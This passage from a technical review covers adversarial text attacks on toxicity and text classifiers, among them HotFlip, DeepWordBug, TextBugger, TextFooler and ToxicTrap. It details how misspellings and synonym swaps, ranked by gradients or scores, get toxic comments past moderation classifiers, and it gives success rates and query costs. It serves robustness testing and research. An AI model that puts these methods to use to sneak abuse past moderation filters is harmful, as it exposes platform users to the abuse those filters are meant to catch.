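The paper doesn't report how many comments reached the non-toxic band. It prints seven comments edited with DistFlip-10, and only three of those scored below 0.3. One of the seven had scored 0.69 before the attack, so it was already "uncertain". If the 136 comments included others like it, they could never have left the toxic band because they started outside it, and counting them as attempts would have lowered the success rate.

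Gil and colleagues also asked whether people still found the edited comments toxic. Five annotators judged a mix of 150 toxic, benign and edited texts. They called 89.8 percent of the original toxic texts toxic and 87.6 percent of the edited ones, a difference of about one text if the three groups were equal in size.

The edited texts in this check came from DistFlip-5, but the comments sent to Perspective came from DistFlip+. DistFlip-5 makes more flips, so its texts were probably harder to read, and the check may understate how toxic the DistFlip+ texts seemed. The check still doesn't show how many of the 57 successful comments readers would have called toxic, because nobody judged those comments separately.

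### Classifiers that read word pieces

Many newer toxicity classifiers are transformers such as BERT, and HotFlip's character version doesn't work on them. A tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed list, which has about 30,000 entries for BERT. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into several pieces. The network receives a vector, called an embedding, for each piece rather than each letter, so there are no letter gradients for HotFlip to compare.

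A typo also changes how the tokenizer splits a word. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which stays whole, and "bosfon", which breaks into "bo", "sf" and "on". Swapping one piece for another can't reproduce this change, because one piece becomes three.

The same estimate does work for whole pieces. If $e_r$ is the embedding of the current piece and $e_w$ that of its replacement, then

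$$\Delta J \approx (e_w - e_r)^{\top} \nabla_{e_r} J.$$

*AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a toolkit for explaining the predictions of language models, uses this estimate to replace words and adds a version that targets a chosen label. With three or more classes, a tester could use that version to search for replacements that produce the label "benign" rather than just any wrong label. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same estimate to edit a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from it.

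A piece is often a whole word, so replacing it can change the meaning far more than a typo does. The tester then has to rely on the similarity limits from the previous section, despite their gaps.

### Searching over mixtures of pieces

Some later attacks use the gradient for many small steps instead of one large jump. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduces GBDA, which gives every piece in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feeds the network a weighted mixture of their embeddings. Because the weights can change gradually, the program can adjust them by gradient descent and then draw actual pieces from the result. *TextGrad* (2022) describes a related attack that draws 20 texts and keeps the most fluent of those that fool the classifier. If none do, it starts again, up to 10 times. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples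 for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, change the embeddings directly and then convert the results back into text.

Liu and colleagues used mixtures to make misspellings. Their attack, CWBA, uses gradients to find the most influential words and splits each into at least three pieces. It keeps the first and last pieces and searches for a new middle. Penalties favour a middle that looks like the original and has the same length. On AG News, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1 to 3.2 percent.

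The finished text has to go through the tokenizer again, which may split it differently than the search did. This happened to 31.2 percent of the altered words, but Liu and colleagues found that it made only about 3 percent of the attacks fail.

They report an average of 6.1 queries per text for CWBA, against 319 for DeepWordBug. These counts don't measure the same work, because CWBA adjusts its mixtures for up to 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and the 6.1 can't include those steps. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed both attacks on AG News and found that CWBA took 174 seconds per text and DeepWordBug less than one.

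### Comparing gradients with measured scores

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested whether gradients help against word-piece models. Their attack, Charmer, uses only scores. It tries a test character, normally a space, at every position, picks the 20 positions where the loss rises most, and then tries every symbol in the alphabet at those positions. For a text of 200 characters and a 96-symbol alphabet, this takes about 2,300 forward passes per edit. Trying every single-character change, including insertions and deletions, would take almost 39,000.

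On AG News, Charmer succeeded against 98.51 percent of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. CWBA reached 86.72 percent, TextGrad 85.85 percent and GBDA 42.09 percent. These attacks make different kinds of edit, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the gradient. A second version of Charmer is a better comparison because it makes the same kinds of edit but chooses them with gradients and mixtures. It reached 86.94 percent, needed about twice as many character changes, and took almost as long per text (8.15 seconds against 8.74). Its success rate was also lower on the other four datasets.

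GBDA's results show how much these figures depend on the set-up. Liu and colleagues also ran GBDA on AG News, where it lowered their BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1 to 3.5 percent, a success rate of about 96 percent. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got 42 percent with the same attack, dataset and type of model. The two groups used different trained copies of BERT, and their settings may also have differed, but neither paper explains the gap.

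Gradients are still useful for making a shortlist, as in HotFlip+. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) studies an attack that edits a passage until a search engine ranks it highly. At each step, the program picks a token at random, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacements, and runs the model on each. It keeps the best replacement only if it improves the result. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compares gradient and random shortlists for the same kind of attack and finds that the gradient shortlist is equally effective with fewer candidates.

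*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports a faster way to build the shortlist. The attack adds a string of tokens to a language model's prompt, and a small predictor estimates the gradient from the model's internal values, so the attack doesn't need a backward pass. It still uses the true loss to choose which token to keep. It tried edits 1.5 to 3 times as fast as with exact gradients.

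None of these recent attacks targeted a toxicity classifier, and there seems to be little new work on gradient attacks against text classifiers of any kind. The overview of white-box attacks in *PivotAttack* (2026) covers HotFlip, then GBDA, and ends with TextGrad.

In *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022) attacked word-piece models that detect abuse, but they used attention weights instead of gradients to choose which words to target. Misspelling those words succeeded in 73.1 percent of attempts on one dataset and 93.5 percent on the other. Replacing or adding words under strict similarity limits succeeded in 4.03 and 49.8 percent, respectively.

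The misspelling rates probably overstate the risk to a platform. One printed example misspells 10 of the 23 words in a tweet, far more than most of the limits in the previous section allow. Another is a remark about carbon footprints that seems harmless, so the rates may include benign comments that the attack caused the classifier to flag as toxic.

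## Misspelling the words that matter: DeepWordBug and TextBugger

A tester who can see a model's scores but not its gradients can still change a text, submit it and see how much the score moves. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack built on this idea. DeepWordBug measures the effect of an edit exactly, rather than estimating it from the gradient as HotFlip does, but each measurement requires a query.

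Testing every misspelling of every word would take too many queries, so DeepWordBug uses its queries to find the words that most affect the classifier's score, then misspells those words.

### Ranking the words

In this example, which uses invented scores, the program starts with the mild insult "You are a clueless clown" and a classifier that flags texts scoring 0.5 or more. It submits this seed text, which scores 0.90, and then ranks the words by replacing each in turn with a placeholder.

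| Word replaced | New score | Importance (fall in score) |
|---|---|---|
| You | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| are | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| clueless | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| clown | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The ranking takes six queries, one for the seed text and one for each word. The program then misspells "clown", and the score falls to 0.61 on the seventh query. The comment still counts as toxic, so the program keeps that edit and misspells "clueless" too. The score falls to 0.34 on the eighth query, and the attack succeeds.

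If the program tries $k$ misspellings of each word, attacking a text of $n$ words takes at most $1 + n + kn$ queries. For 50 words and five misspellings, that is 301 queries. A greedy search that reconsiders all the unedited words after each edit could take 6,376.

The search uses fewer queries because it ranks the words only once, on the seed text. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) measured how much this lowers the success rate. They attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with synonym swaps, varying the search while keeping the allowed edits fixed. With synonyms from the HowNet dictionary, the full greedy search succeeded on 93.2 percent of attempts with an average of 3,668 queries, while ranking by placeholder succeeded on 92.3 percent with 344. With a different source of synonyms, the success rate fell more, from 39.5 to 33.2 percent.

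Under that second source, ranking the words by gradient also gave 33.2 percent, but with 55 queries instead of 187. The difference of 132 is close to the average length of a Yelp review, which Gao and colleagues put at about 130 words. We would expect this if the other ranking method uses one query per word.

Yoo and colleagues also tried the words in random order, which worked surprisingly well, with success rates of 29.9 percent using the second source and 72.3 percent using HowNet. Their search can continue through the whole text, so a random order eventually reaches the important words. Ranking the words matters more when the tester allows only a few to be changed.

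### DeepWordBug's four scores

Gao and colleagues call the placeholder method the replace-one score. They also propose a head score, which measures how much a word adds to the text before it, and a tail score, which measures how much it adds to the text after it. If $F$ is the classifier's score for the original label and $x_i'$ is the placeholder, then

$$\text{replace-one}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_i', \ldots, x_n)$$

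$$\text{head}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{tail}(x_i) = F(x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_n)$$

$$\text{combined}(x_i) = \text{head}(x_i) + \lambda \, \text{tail}(x_i)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the tail score.

The combined score can help when a comment contains more than one insult. In "You clown, you fool", either insult is enough to get the comment flagged, so replacing only one barely lowers the toxicity score. These scores are again invented, with $\lambda = 1$.

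| Word | Replace-one | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| clown | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| you | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| fool | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The head score picks out the first insult and the tail score picks out the last. Replace-one still ranks both insults highest, but by so small a margin that a harmless word could easily outrank them in a longer comment. The combined score takes $2n$ queries instead of $n + 1$, because the program has to submit every beginning and every ending of the text.

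### Four edits and a fixed budget

DeepWordBug misspells a word by swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a random letter, deleting a letter, or inserting one. A swap adds 2 to the edit distance, and each of the other edits adds 1. In their main tests, Gao and colleagues limited the edit distance to 30.

After ranking the words, the published procedure misspells them in order until it reaches the limit, without querying the classifier again to check whether the verdict has changed. Yoo and colleagues' version does check, and stops at the first success. It helps to know which version a paper used, because the original may damage a text much more than necessary.

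With single-letter substitutions, a limit of 30 edits allows 30 misspelled words. That is 16 percent of an average email in Gao and colleagues' spam data, but almost three-quarters of an average AG News item, which has 41 words. In one email they print as a successful example, 14 of the 23 words are misspelled.

The DeepWordBug paper tests the attack on eight datasets of news, reviews, encyclopedia topics, questions and spam, but none of toxic comments. The table shows the average fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. Against the character-level network, the attack ranks and replaces single characters instead of words.

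| How the attack chose what to edit | Word-level network | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Size of gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-one | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The gradient row contains an error for AG News, where the accuracies imply a fall of 46 percent but the printed figure is 10.13 percent, the same as for the dataset below it. Correcting this raises the word-level average from 16.5 to about 21 percent, still far behind the measured scores. The method also uses only the size of the gradient, so it isn't a test of HotFlip, which compares the slopes of particular replacements.

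On AG News, misspelling random words lowered the word-level network's accuracy only from 90.5 to 89.3 percent, while misspelling the words ranked highest by the combined score lowered it to 24.8. But 30 random words out of 41 would include most of the important ones, so the random edits should have done much more damage. Gao and colleagues don't discuss this, and the gap between random and ranked edits is somewhat suspect.

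### Why a misspelling works

A word-level classifier gives all unknown words the same vector, so it hardly matters how the program misspells an insult. Gao and colleagues compared the four edits on AG News and found similar results, except that swaps used up the edit limit twice as fast.

The unknown vector isn't always neutral, however. In the spam data, 70 percent of unknown words came from spam, so misspelling made an honest email look like spam more easily than it made spam look honest. A toxicity classifier could have a similar bias if its training comments contain many disguised insults. Misspelling an insult would then replace one sign of abuse with another.

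A misspelling can also produce a different real word. Substituting one letter turns "fool" into "food", and DeepWordBug, unlike HotFlip, has no rule against this. Gao and colleagues consider it very unlikely, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. But their calculation treats misspellings as random strings, and a string one letter away from a real word is much more likely to be another word, especially if it is short.

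When a typo makes a word-piece classifier split a word differently, the new pieces may be unrelated to the original word. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), adding a third "s" to "assembly" splits it into "ass" and "sembly". The second piece is so rare that a model may have learned little about it, and the first could make a harmless comment look rude. *TokSuite* (2025) finds that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to handle typos worse than those that always use small pieces, because one wrong letter changes the split more.

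A model that sees parts of words might cope better with misspellings than one that sees only "unknown", and seeing letters does help against random typos. In *CharacterBERT* (2020), a version of BERT that builds each word from its characters scored about 5 F1 points above ordinary BERT when 40 percent of the words in medical test sentences had typos, and less than 1 point above it on clean text.

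The advantage can reverse when an attacker chooses the typos. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that character and word-piece models were more vulnerable than word-level ones. The choice of misspelling matters as well as the choice of word, because each misspelling gives such a model a different input and the attacker another chance to find one that works, whereas a word-level model maps most misspellings to the same "unknown" token. On film reviews, the best single letter swap lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3 to 64.1 percent. When the attacker could also drop, add or replace a letter, a single edit lowered it to 45.8 percent.

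Which word is misspelled matters even when nobody is attacking. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, imitated ordinary typing mistakes and found that typos in informative words did more damage than typos elsewhere. Larger models may cope better. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews tests in which GPT-4 came close to human readers in handling misspellings. But ordinary misspellings are a milder test than those a search picks for their effect.

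People can usually recognize a misspelled word from its remaining letters and the words around it. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which swapped letters slowed readers by only about 11 percent. Pruthi and colleagues kept the first and last letters in place because earlier studies suggest that readers rely on them. DeepWordBug has no such rule, and some of the examples in its paper change the first letter.

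### How TextBugger searches

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, added a step that narrows the search to the toxic sentences, and let the classifier's score decide how to edit each word. With score access, TextBugger works like this:

1. It splits the comment into sentences and submits each one separately. It discards any sentence that the classifier doesn't label toxic by itself and starts with the one that scores highest.
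2. It deletes each word of that sentence in turn and ranks the words by how much the score falls.
3. It makes five edited versions of the top word, submits them all, and keeps the one that lowers the toxicity score most.
4. It checks that the whole text still has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the seed text. If the verdict is now benign, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it moves on to the next word.

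Suppose a 100-word comment has eight sentences, and the classifier finds two of them toxic, each 12 words long. TextBugger needs 33 queries before it starts editing: one for the comment, eight for the sentences and 24 for the words. Ranking every word in the comment would take 101 queries.

The sentence step can also make the attack miss a weakness. In "I have met many clever people. You are not one of them", the insult depends on both sentences. If the classifier flags the whole comment but neither sentence alone, TextBugger discards both and stops. In such cases, someone testing their own classifier should rank all the words, since they can make the extra queries.

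The similarity check has a comparable drawback. TextBugger checks similarity only after picking the most damaging edit. If the text fails, the attack ends, even if one of the other four versions would have passed.

The five edits combine DeepWordBug's approach with synonym replacement:

- **Insert** puts a space inside a word of fewer than six letters. In longer words, a space might leave two real words.
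- **Delete** removes a random letter other than the first or last, as in "folish".
- **Swap** exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word of more than four letters, as in "fooilsh".
- **Character substitution** uses a symbol that looks similar or a neighbouring key.
- **Word substitution** uses one of the five nearest words in a table of word vectors, such as "silly" for "foolish".

TextBugger also has a white-box variant, which skips the sentence step and ranks words by the gradient of the toxicity score with respect to each word. The program still tries all five edits and compares their real scores, so the gradient replaces only the ranking queries.

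### TextBugger on toxic comments

Li and colleagues used the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first Kaggle competition. They counted a comment as toxic if it had any of the six abuse labels, and took 12,630 toxic comments and the same number of benign ones. They left out comments that were longer than 200 words or had many repeated characters. The comments with repeated characters probably overlap with the repetitive profanity on which HotFlip needed the most flips, so leaving them out may have made the attack look easier.

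TextBugger tests its white-box attack on three of its own classifiers and its score-access attack on five others. The comparison column gives DeepWordBug's success rate for the score-access tests. For the white-box tests, it gives the success rate of the better of two attacks that shift word vectors along the gradient and then pick the nearest real words.

| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Comparison attack | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed |
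|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (white-box) | 88.5% | 33.9% | 92.3% | 10.3% |
| Convolutional network (white-box) | 93.5% | 27.0% | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| Recurrent network (white-box) | 90.7% | 30.3% | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
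| Aylien Offensive Detector | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

Editing a random 10 percent of the words succeeded on at most 1.4 percent of attempts against the three white-box classifiers, which supports the case for ranking. The convolutional network misclassified 6.5 percent of comments before any attack, but random edits succeeded on only 0.5 percent, so Li and colleagues must have left comments that the classifier had already got wrong out of their success rates.

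The average comment had 55 words, so TextBugger changed about six words to fool the logistic regression and about two to fool ParallelDots. ParallelDots was a weak classifier even before the attack. Its accuracy was 72.4 percent, and guessing would have scored 50 percent because half the comments were toxic. DeepWordBug did almost as well against ParallelDots as TextBugger did.

Elsewhere TextBugger's lead is much larger, but the two attacks didn't work under the same limits. DeepWordBug changed a fixed 10 percent of the words and made one random misspelling of each, while TextBugger could choose among five kinds of edit and had no cap on changed words. On Aylien, TextBugger changed 32 percent of the words, which may explain its higher success rate there. On the other four score-access classifiers, it succeeded more often than DeepWordBug while changing fewer words, which is better evidence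 that choosing the edit by score helps.

For the IBM and Facebook classifiers in the table, the companies supplied only the software. Li and colleagues trained both classifiers on the Kaggle comments, so those rows don't describe a moderation product that either company sold. The Perspective figure uses a threshold of 0.5.

All of these systems date from 2018. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which promised fixes in their next versions. The method still works, though. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried DeepWordBug on text written by language models, and it succeeded on 73 to 78 percent of attempts against three hate-speech detectors.

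Against the five score-access classifiers, TextBugger used character substitution most often and word substitution least. Its results on toxic comments therefore mainly reflect the effect of misspellings, which spelling correction or character normalisation can partly undo. For *TaeBench*, Zhu and colleagues later used both TextBugger and DeepWordBug to try to get toxic text classified as benign.

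### Whether people still understood the texts

Li and colleagues showed 500 original and 500 edited texts to 297 crowd workers. All the edited texts had fooled a classifier. The workers correctly labeled 95.5 percent of the originals and 94.9 percent of the edited texts, so the edits seem to have made little difference to readers.

Those figures combine toxic comments with film reviews. The reviews, like the news items in HotFlip's reader test, are probably easier to recognise than comments after several edits. If half the edited texts were reviews and the workers labelled every review correctly, they would have labelled only 89.8 percent of the comments correctly.

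The workers also marked anything that looked wrong. They noticed 30.1 percent of the program's edits and 38.0 percent of the mistakes that were already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to spot, and substituted words were the hardest.

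## Replacing words with synonyms: TextFooler and ToxicTrap

A spelling checker can undo many of the edits that DeepWordBug and TextBugger make, but not synonym replacements, because the synonyms are spelled correctly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack that uses only synonyms. Like DeepWordBug, it needs access to the classifier's scores and edits the most important words first.

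### How TextFooler chooses a word and its replacement

TextFooler ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the score of the correct label falls. If $X$ is the text, $X_{\setminus i}$ the text without word $i$, and $F_Y$ the score of the correct label $Y$, the importance of the word is

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i}).$$

If the deletion changes the label to $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score:

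$$I_i = \bigl[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})\bigr] + \bigl[F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\bigr].$$

This bonus can change the order of the words only when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the scores add up to 1, so the second bracket equals the first and the bonus doubles the word's importance. The order stays the same because a word whose deletion changes the label already lowers the original label's score more than any word whose deletion doesn't.

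The program then skips function words such as "the" and works through the rest in order of importance. For each word, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech and tries each remaining one in the word's place. If the sentence similarity stays high enough, it submits the edited text to the classifier.

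Suppose the most important word in a long comment is "clown", the classifier flags comments that score 0.5 or more, and the minimum sentence similarity is 0.84. The figures in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Sentence similarity | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| buffoon | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| jester | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| comedian | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| circus | 0.79 | not submitted |

Both "jester" and "comedian" change the classification. TextFooler keeps "jester" because it leaves the text more similar to the original, although "comedian" lowers the score further. If neither had been on the list, TextFooler would have kept "buffoon" and moved on to the next word.

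TextBugger, by contrast, always keeps the version with the lowest score. TextFooler's rule favours a closer match in meaning, but it can leave a successful text just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold might catch many of those texts.

### Word vectors that separate opposites

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because they are based on the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in very similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

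TextFooler uses vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted to fix this. Their method, counter-fitting, moves the vectors so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max\bigl(0, \cos(u', w')\bigr) + \sum_{\text{synonyms}} \bigl(1 - \cos(u', w')\bigr) + \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max\bigl(0, d(u', w') - d(u, w)\bigr).$$

Here $u$ and $w$ are the original vectors of two words, $u'$ and $w'$ are the adjusted ones, and $d = 1 - \cos$ is the distance between two vectors. The first sum pushes the vectors of opposites apart until they are at right angles, and the second pulls those of synonyms together. The third penalises moving a word's vector away from its original neighbours, which keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly in place.

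Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted word vectors using 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from two collections. After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Fully separated opposites have vectors at right angles, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0, so TextFooler can't swap one for the other because it requires at least 0.7.

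This helps less with insults, because words like "idiot" and "neighbour" aren't opposites and the first sum does nothing to separate them. The vectors can also miss a good substitute. Human raters considered "dumb" and "dense" fairly similar, but the two words' vectors were far apart, and counter-fitting didn't correct this.

### TextFooler's own results

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on models that classify reviews and news topics, detect fake news, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. None of these tasks involved abuse. The table gives their results for BERT on 1,000 whole texts from each dataset. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

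| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
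| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The fake-news result is the most relevant to toxicity. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real. The 80.3 percent figure averages both directions. Someone testing a toxicity classifier cares about only one, and the average could badly misstate how hard that direction is.

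Ranking the words made the attack much more effective. When the program changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on the single-sentence reviews fell only to 68.3 percent, compared with 11.5 percent when it used the ranking. Yoo and colleagues found that random order weakened the attack much less, but their search could continue through the whole text.

Removing the sentence-similarity check raised the success rate on those reviews only from 86.6 to 92.8 percent. The check mostly affected the quality of the substitutes. In one review, the program replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off.

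Even with the check, the finished texts drifted far from the originals. The released program required an angular similarity of about 0.84 at each step, but the edited AG News items had an average similarity of 0.57 to the originals, or about 0.69 in angular terms if that figure is a cosine. This is probably because TextFooler checks each new version only against the previous one.

### Substitutes from WordNet and from masked language models

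WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by people, groups words that share a meaning. It lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses the text doesn't use. A masked language model, such as BERT, is a neural network that predicts a missing word from the words around it. Its suggestions fit the sentence but may change its meaning, as when "dog" replaces "cat" in "I like the cat". *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reduces this problem by leaving the original word visible to the model. For some tasks it also uses a synonym dictionary to filter out antonyms, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.

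The best-known attack that uses WordNet is PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) describes how it ranks words by combining the importance of each word with the effect of its best substitute. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024), which adapts the method to Tibetan, gives the formula:

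$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*.$$

$S_i$ is the drop in the correct label's score when a placeholder replaces word $i$, and $\Delta P_i^*$ is the drop when the best substitute replaces it.

The exponentials give the first factor surprisingly little influence. In the example used for DeepWordBug, "clown" had an importance of 0.33 and "a" had an importance of 0, so the formula gives "clown" only $e^{0.33}$, or about 1.4, times the weight of "a". The order therefore depends mostly on how well the substitutes work, and testing them all takes many queries. For a 20-word tweet with 20 substitutes per word, PWWS needs 421 queries before it makes its first edit. A search that ranks words with placeholders needs that many only if it has to try every word.

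### When the synonym removes the insult

Replacing "terrible" with "awful" in a film review leaves the opinion unchanged. Word replacement is more likely to change the meaning of an abusive comment, because the word that raises the toxicity score most is often the insult itself. The program ranks that word first and replaces it first, and the replacement may not be an insult.

Bespalov and colleagues print a tweet that directs a homophobic slur at someone, along with three versions that replace the slur using different sources of substitutes. The counter-fitted vectors supplied another slur for gay men. WordNet supplied "fatigue", probably because the original word is also an old verb meaning "to tire". The masked language model supplied "wolf". The classifier labeled all three versions benign, and the program counted all three as successes, although only the first clearly still contains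 a slur.

A substitute can also preserve the meaning but remove the offence. Another tweet used a swear word to describe a band's arena tour, and the attack replaced it with "lousy". The two words express the same opinion of the tour. But if the annotators called the tweet offensive because of the swearing, "benign" is the right label for the altered version. A stricter similarity limit wouldn't help, because the substitute is a good synonym.

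Some of the seed texts are hardly abusive. In one, the writer says that the neighbours hate him for smoking weed and playing loud music. Replacing "weed" with "pot" changed the classifier's label. This shows that the classifier is unstable, but not that abuse can get through.

An edit can also leave the abuse fully in place. In one tweet, the masked language model replaced only the word "traitors", which wasn't needed to make the text hateful. A longer excerpt in the appendix shows that the edited tweet still includes a demand for the removal of Jews. Bespalov and colleagues say this is one of two examples for which the model failed to produce toxic phrases.

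These cases don't show how often each outcome occurs, because Bespalov and colleagues selected them and report no check by human readers. Zhu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later wrote that no earlier work had controlled the quality of adversarial examples for toxicity classifiers.

When a substitute does keep the comment abusive, it is often a less common word. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) finds that several synonym attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. A rare insult probably appears in few of a classifier's training comments, so failing to detect it is a real weakness and worth finding.

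People may find substitutes that preserve meaning more reliably than programs do. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), people chose words closer in meaning to the originals than all but one of the automated attacks did. An automated test may therefore count many edits that make a comment harmless as successes, and miss insults that a human poster would think of.

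### ToxicTrap's classifiers and recommended recipe

Bespalov and colleagues attacked three classifiers they had trained themselves. Two use DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and were trained on the Jigsaw comments. One of these labels comments as toxic or benign, and the other uses the six labels described earlier. The third uses HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive posts, and classifies tweets as benign, offensive or hate speech.

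The ToxicTrap attacks targeted only toxic texts that the classifier had flagged. The two-class Jigsaw classifier flagged 59.76 percent of the toxic texts in its test set, the multilabel one 65.46 percent, and the tweet classifier 96.62 percent. Given the size of the test sets, that is about 5,300 comments, 5,800 comments and 2,000 tweets.

The recommended recipe ranks words by masking each one, or replacing it with a placeholder. For each word, it then tries the 20 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors and four kinds of misspelling: inserting a letter, deleting a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, and substituting a character that looks similar. The toxic-to-benign goal and the limits on edits are the same as described earlier.

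ToxicTrap also uses misspellings, so it is only partly a synonym attack. But synonyms alone account for most of its success, at least by the program's measure. Without the misspellings, the success rate fell from 99.27 to 96.75 percent on the two-class Jigsaw classifier and from 72.23 to 66.70 percent on tweets.

### Comparing the searches

Bespalov and colleagues ran six searches with the same edits and limits. Four of them rank the words once and then edit them in that order. They rank by masking, deletion, PWWS's weighted saliency, or the size of each word's gradient.

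The other two searches don't change words in a fixed order. Beam search, which HotFlip also uses, re-evaluates every remaining word at each step. A genetic search keeps a large population of edited texts, changes words in them at random positions, and combines pairs of texts by taking each word from one or the other.

| Search | Jigsaw, two classes | Jigsaw, multilabel | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
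| Gradient ranking | 98.72% (27 queries) | 97.72% (30) | 67.56% (50) |
| Deletion ranking | 99.21% (48) | 98.63% (50) | 71.46% (48) |
| Masking ranking | 99.27% (48) | 98.75% (49) | 72.23% (48) |
| Weighted saliency | 99.19% (407) | 98.51% (420) | 74.71% (179) |
| Genetic search | 92.67% (846) | 88.91% (877) | 80.49% (1,026) |
| Beam search | 99.68% (659) | 99.54% (756) | 90.07% (442) |

On the two-class Jigsaw classifier, the attack used 27 queries per text when it ranked words by gradient and 48 when it ranked them by masking. White-box access to the gradients therefore saved the ranking queries, but the success rate was almost the same.

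On tweets, even that saving disappeared. Ranking the words in a short text takes few queries, so using gradients could save only a few. The gradient ranking also seems to have been worse, because the attack changed an average of 24 percent of the words, compared with 19 percent under masking. Trying substitutes for the extra words took more queries, which offset the saving.

Using gradients also saved little or no time. The run on the two-class Jigsaw classifier took 883 seconds with gradients and 939 with masking. On tweets, it took 581 seconds with gradients and 425 with masking. A query count may leave out the work of computing gradients, and someone testing a classifier on their own hardware usually cares more about time than about queries.

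Changing the search had a much larger effect. With the same classifier, edits and limits, attacks on tweets succeeded 72.23 percent of the time with masking and 90.07 percent with beam search. Masking therefore missed a working edit for at least 64 percent of the tweets it failed on, since its failure rate was 27.77 percent and beam search's was 9.93 percent.

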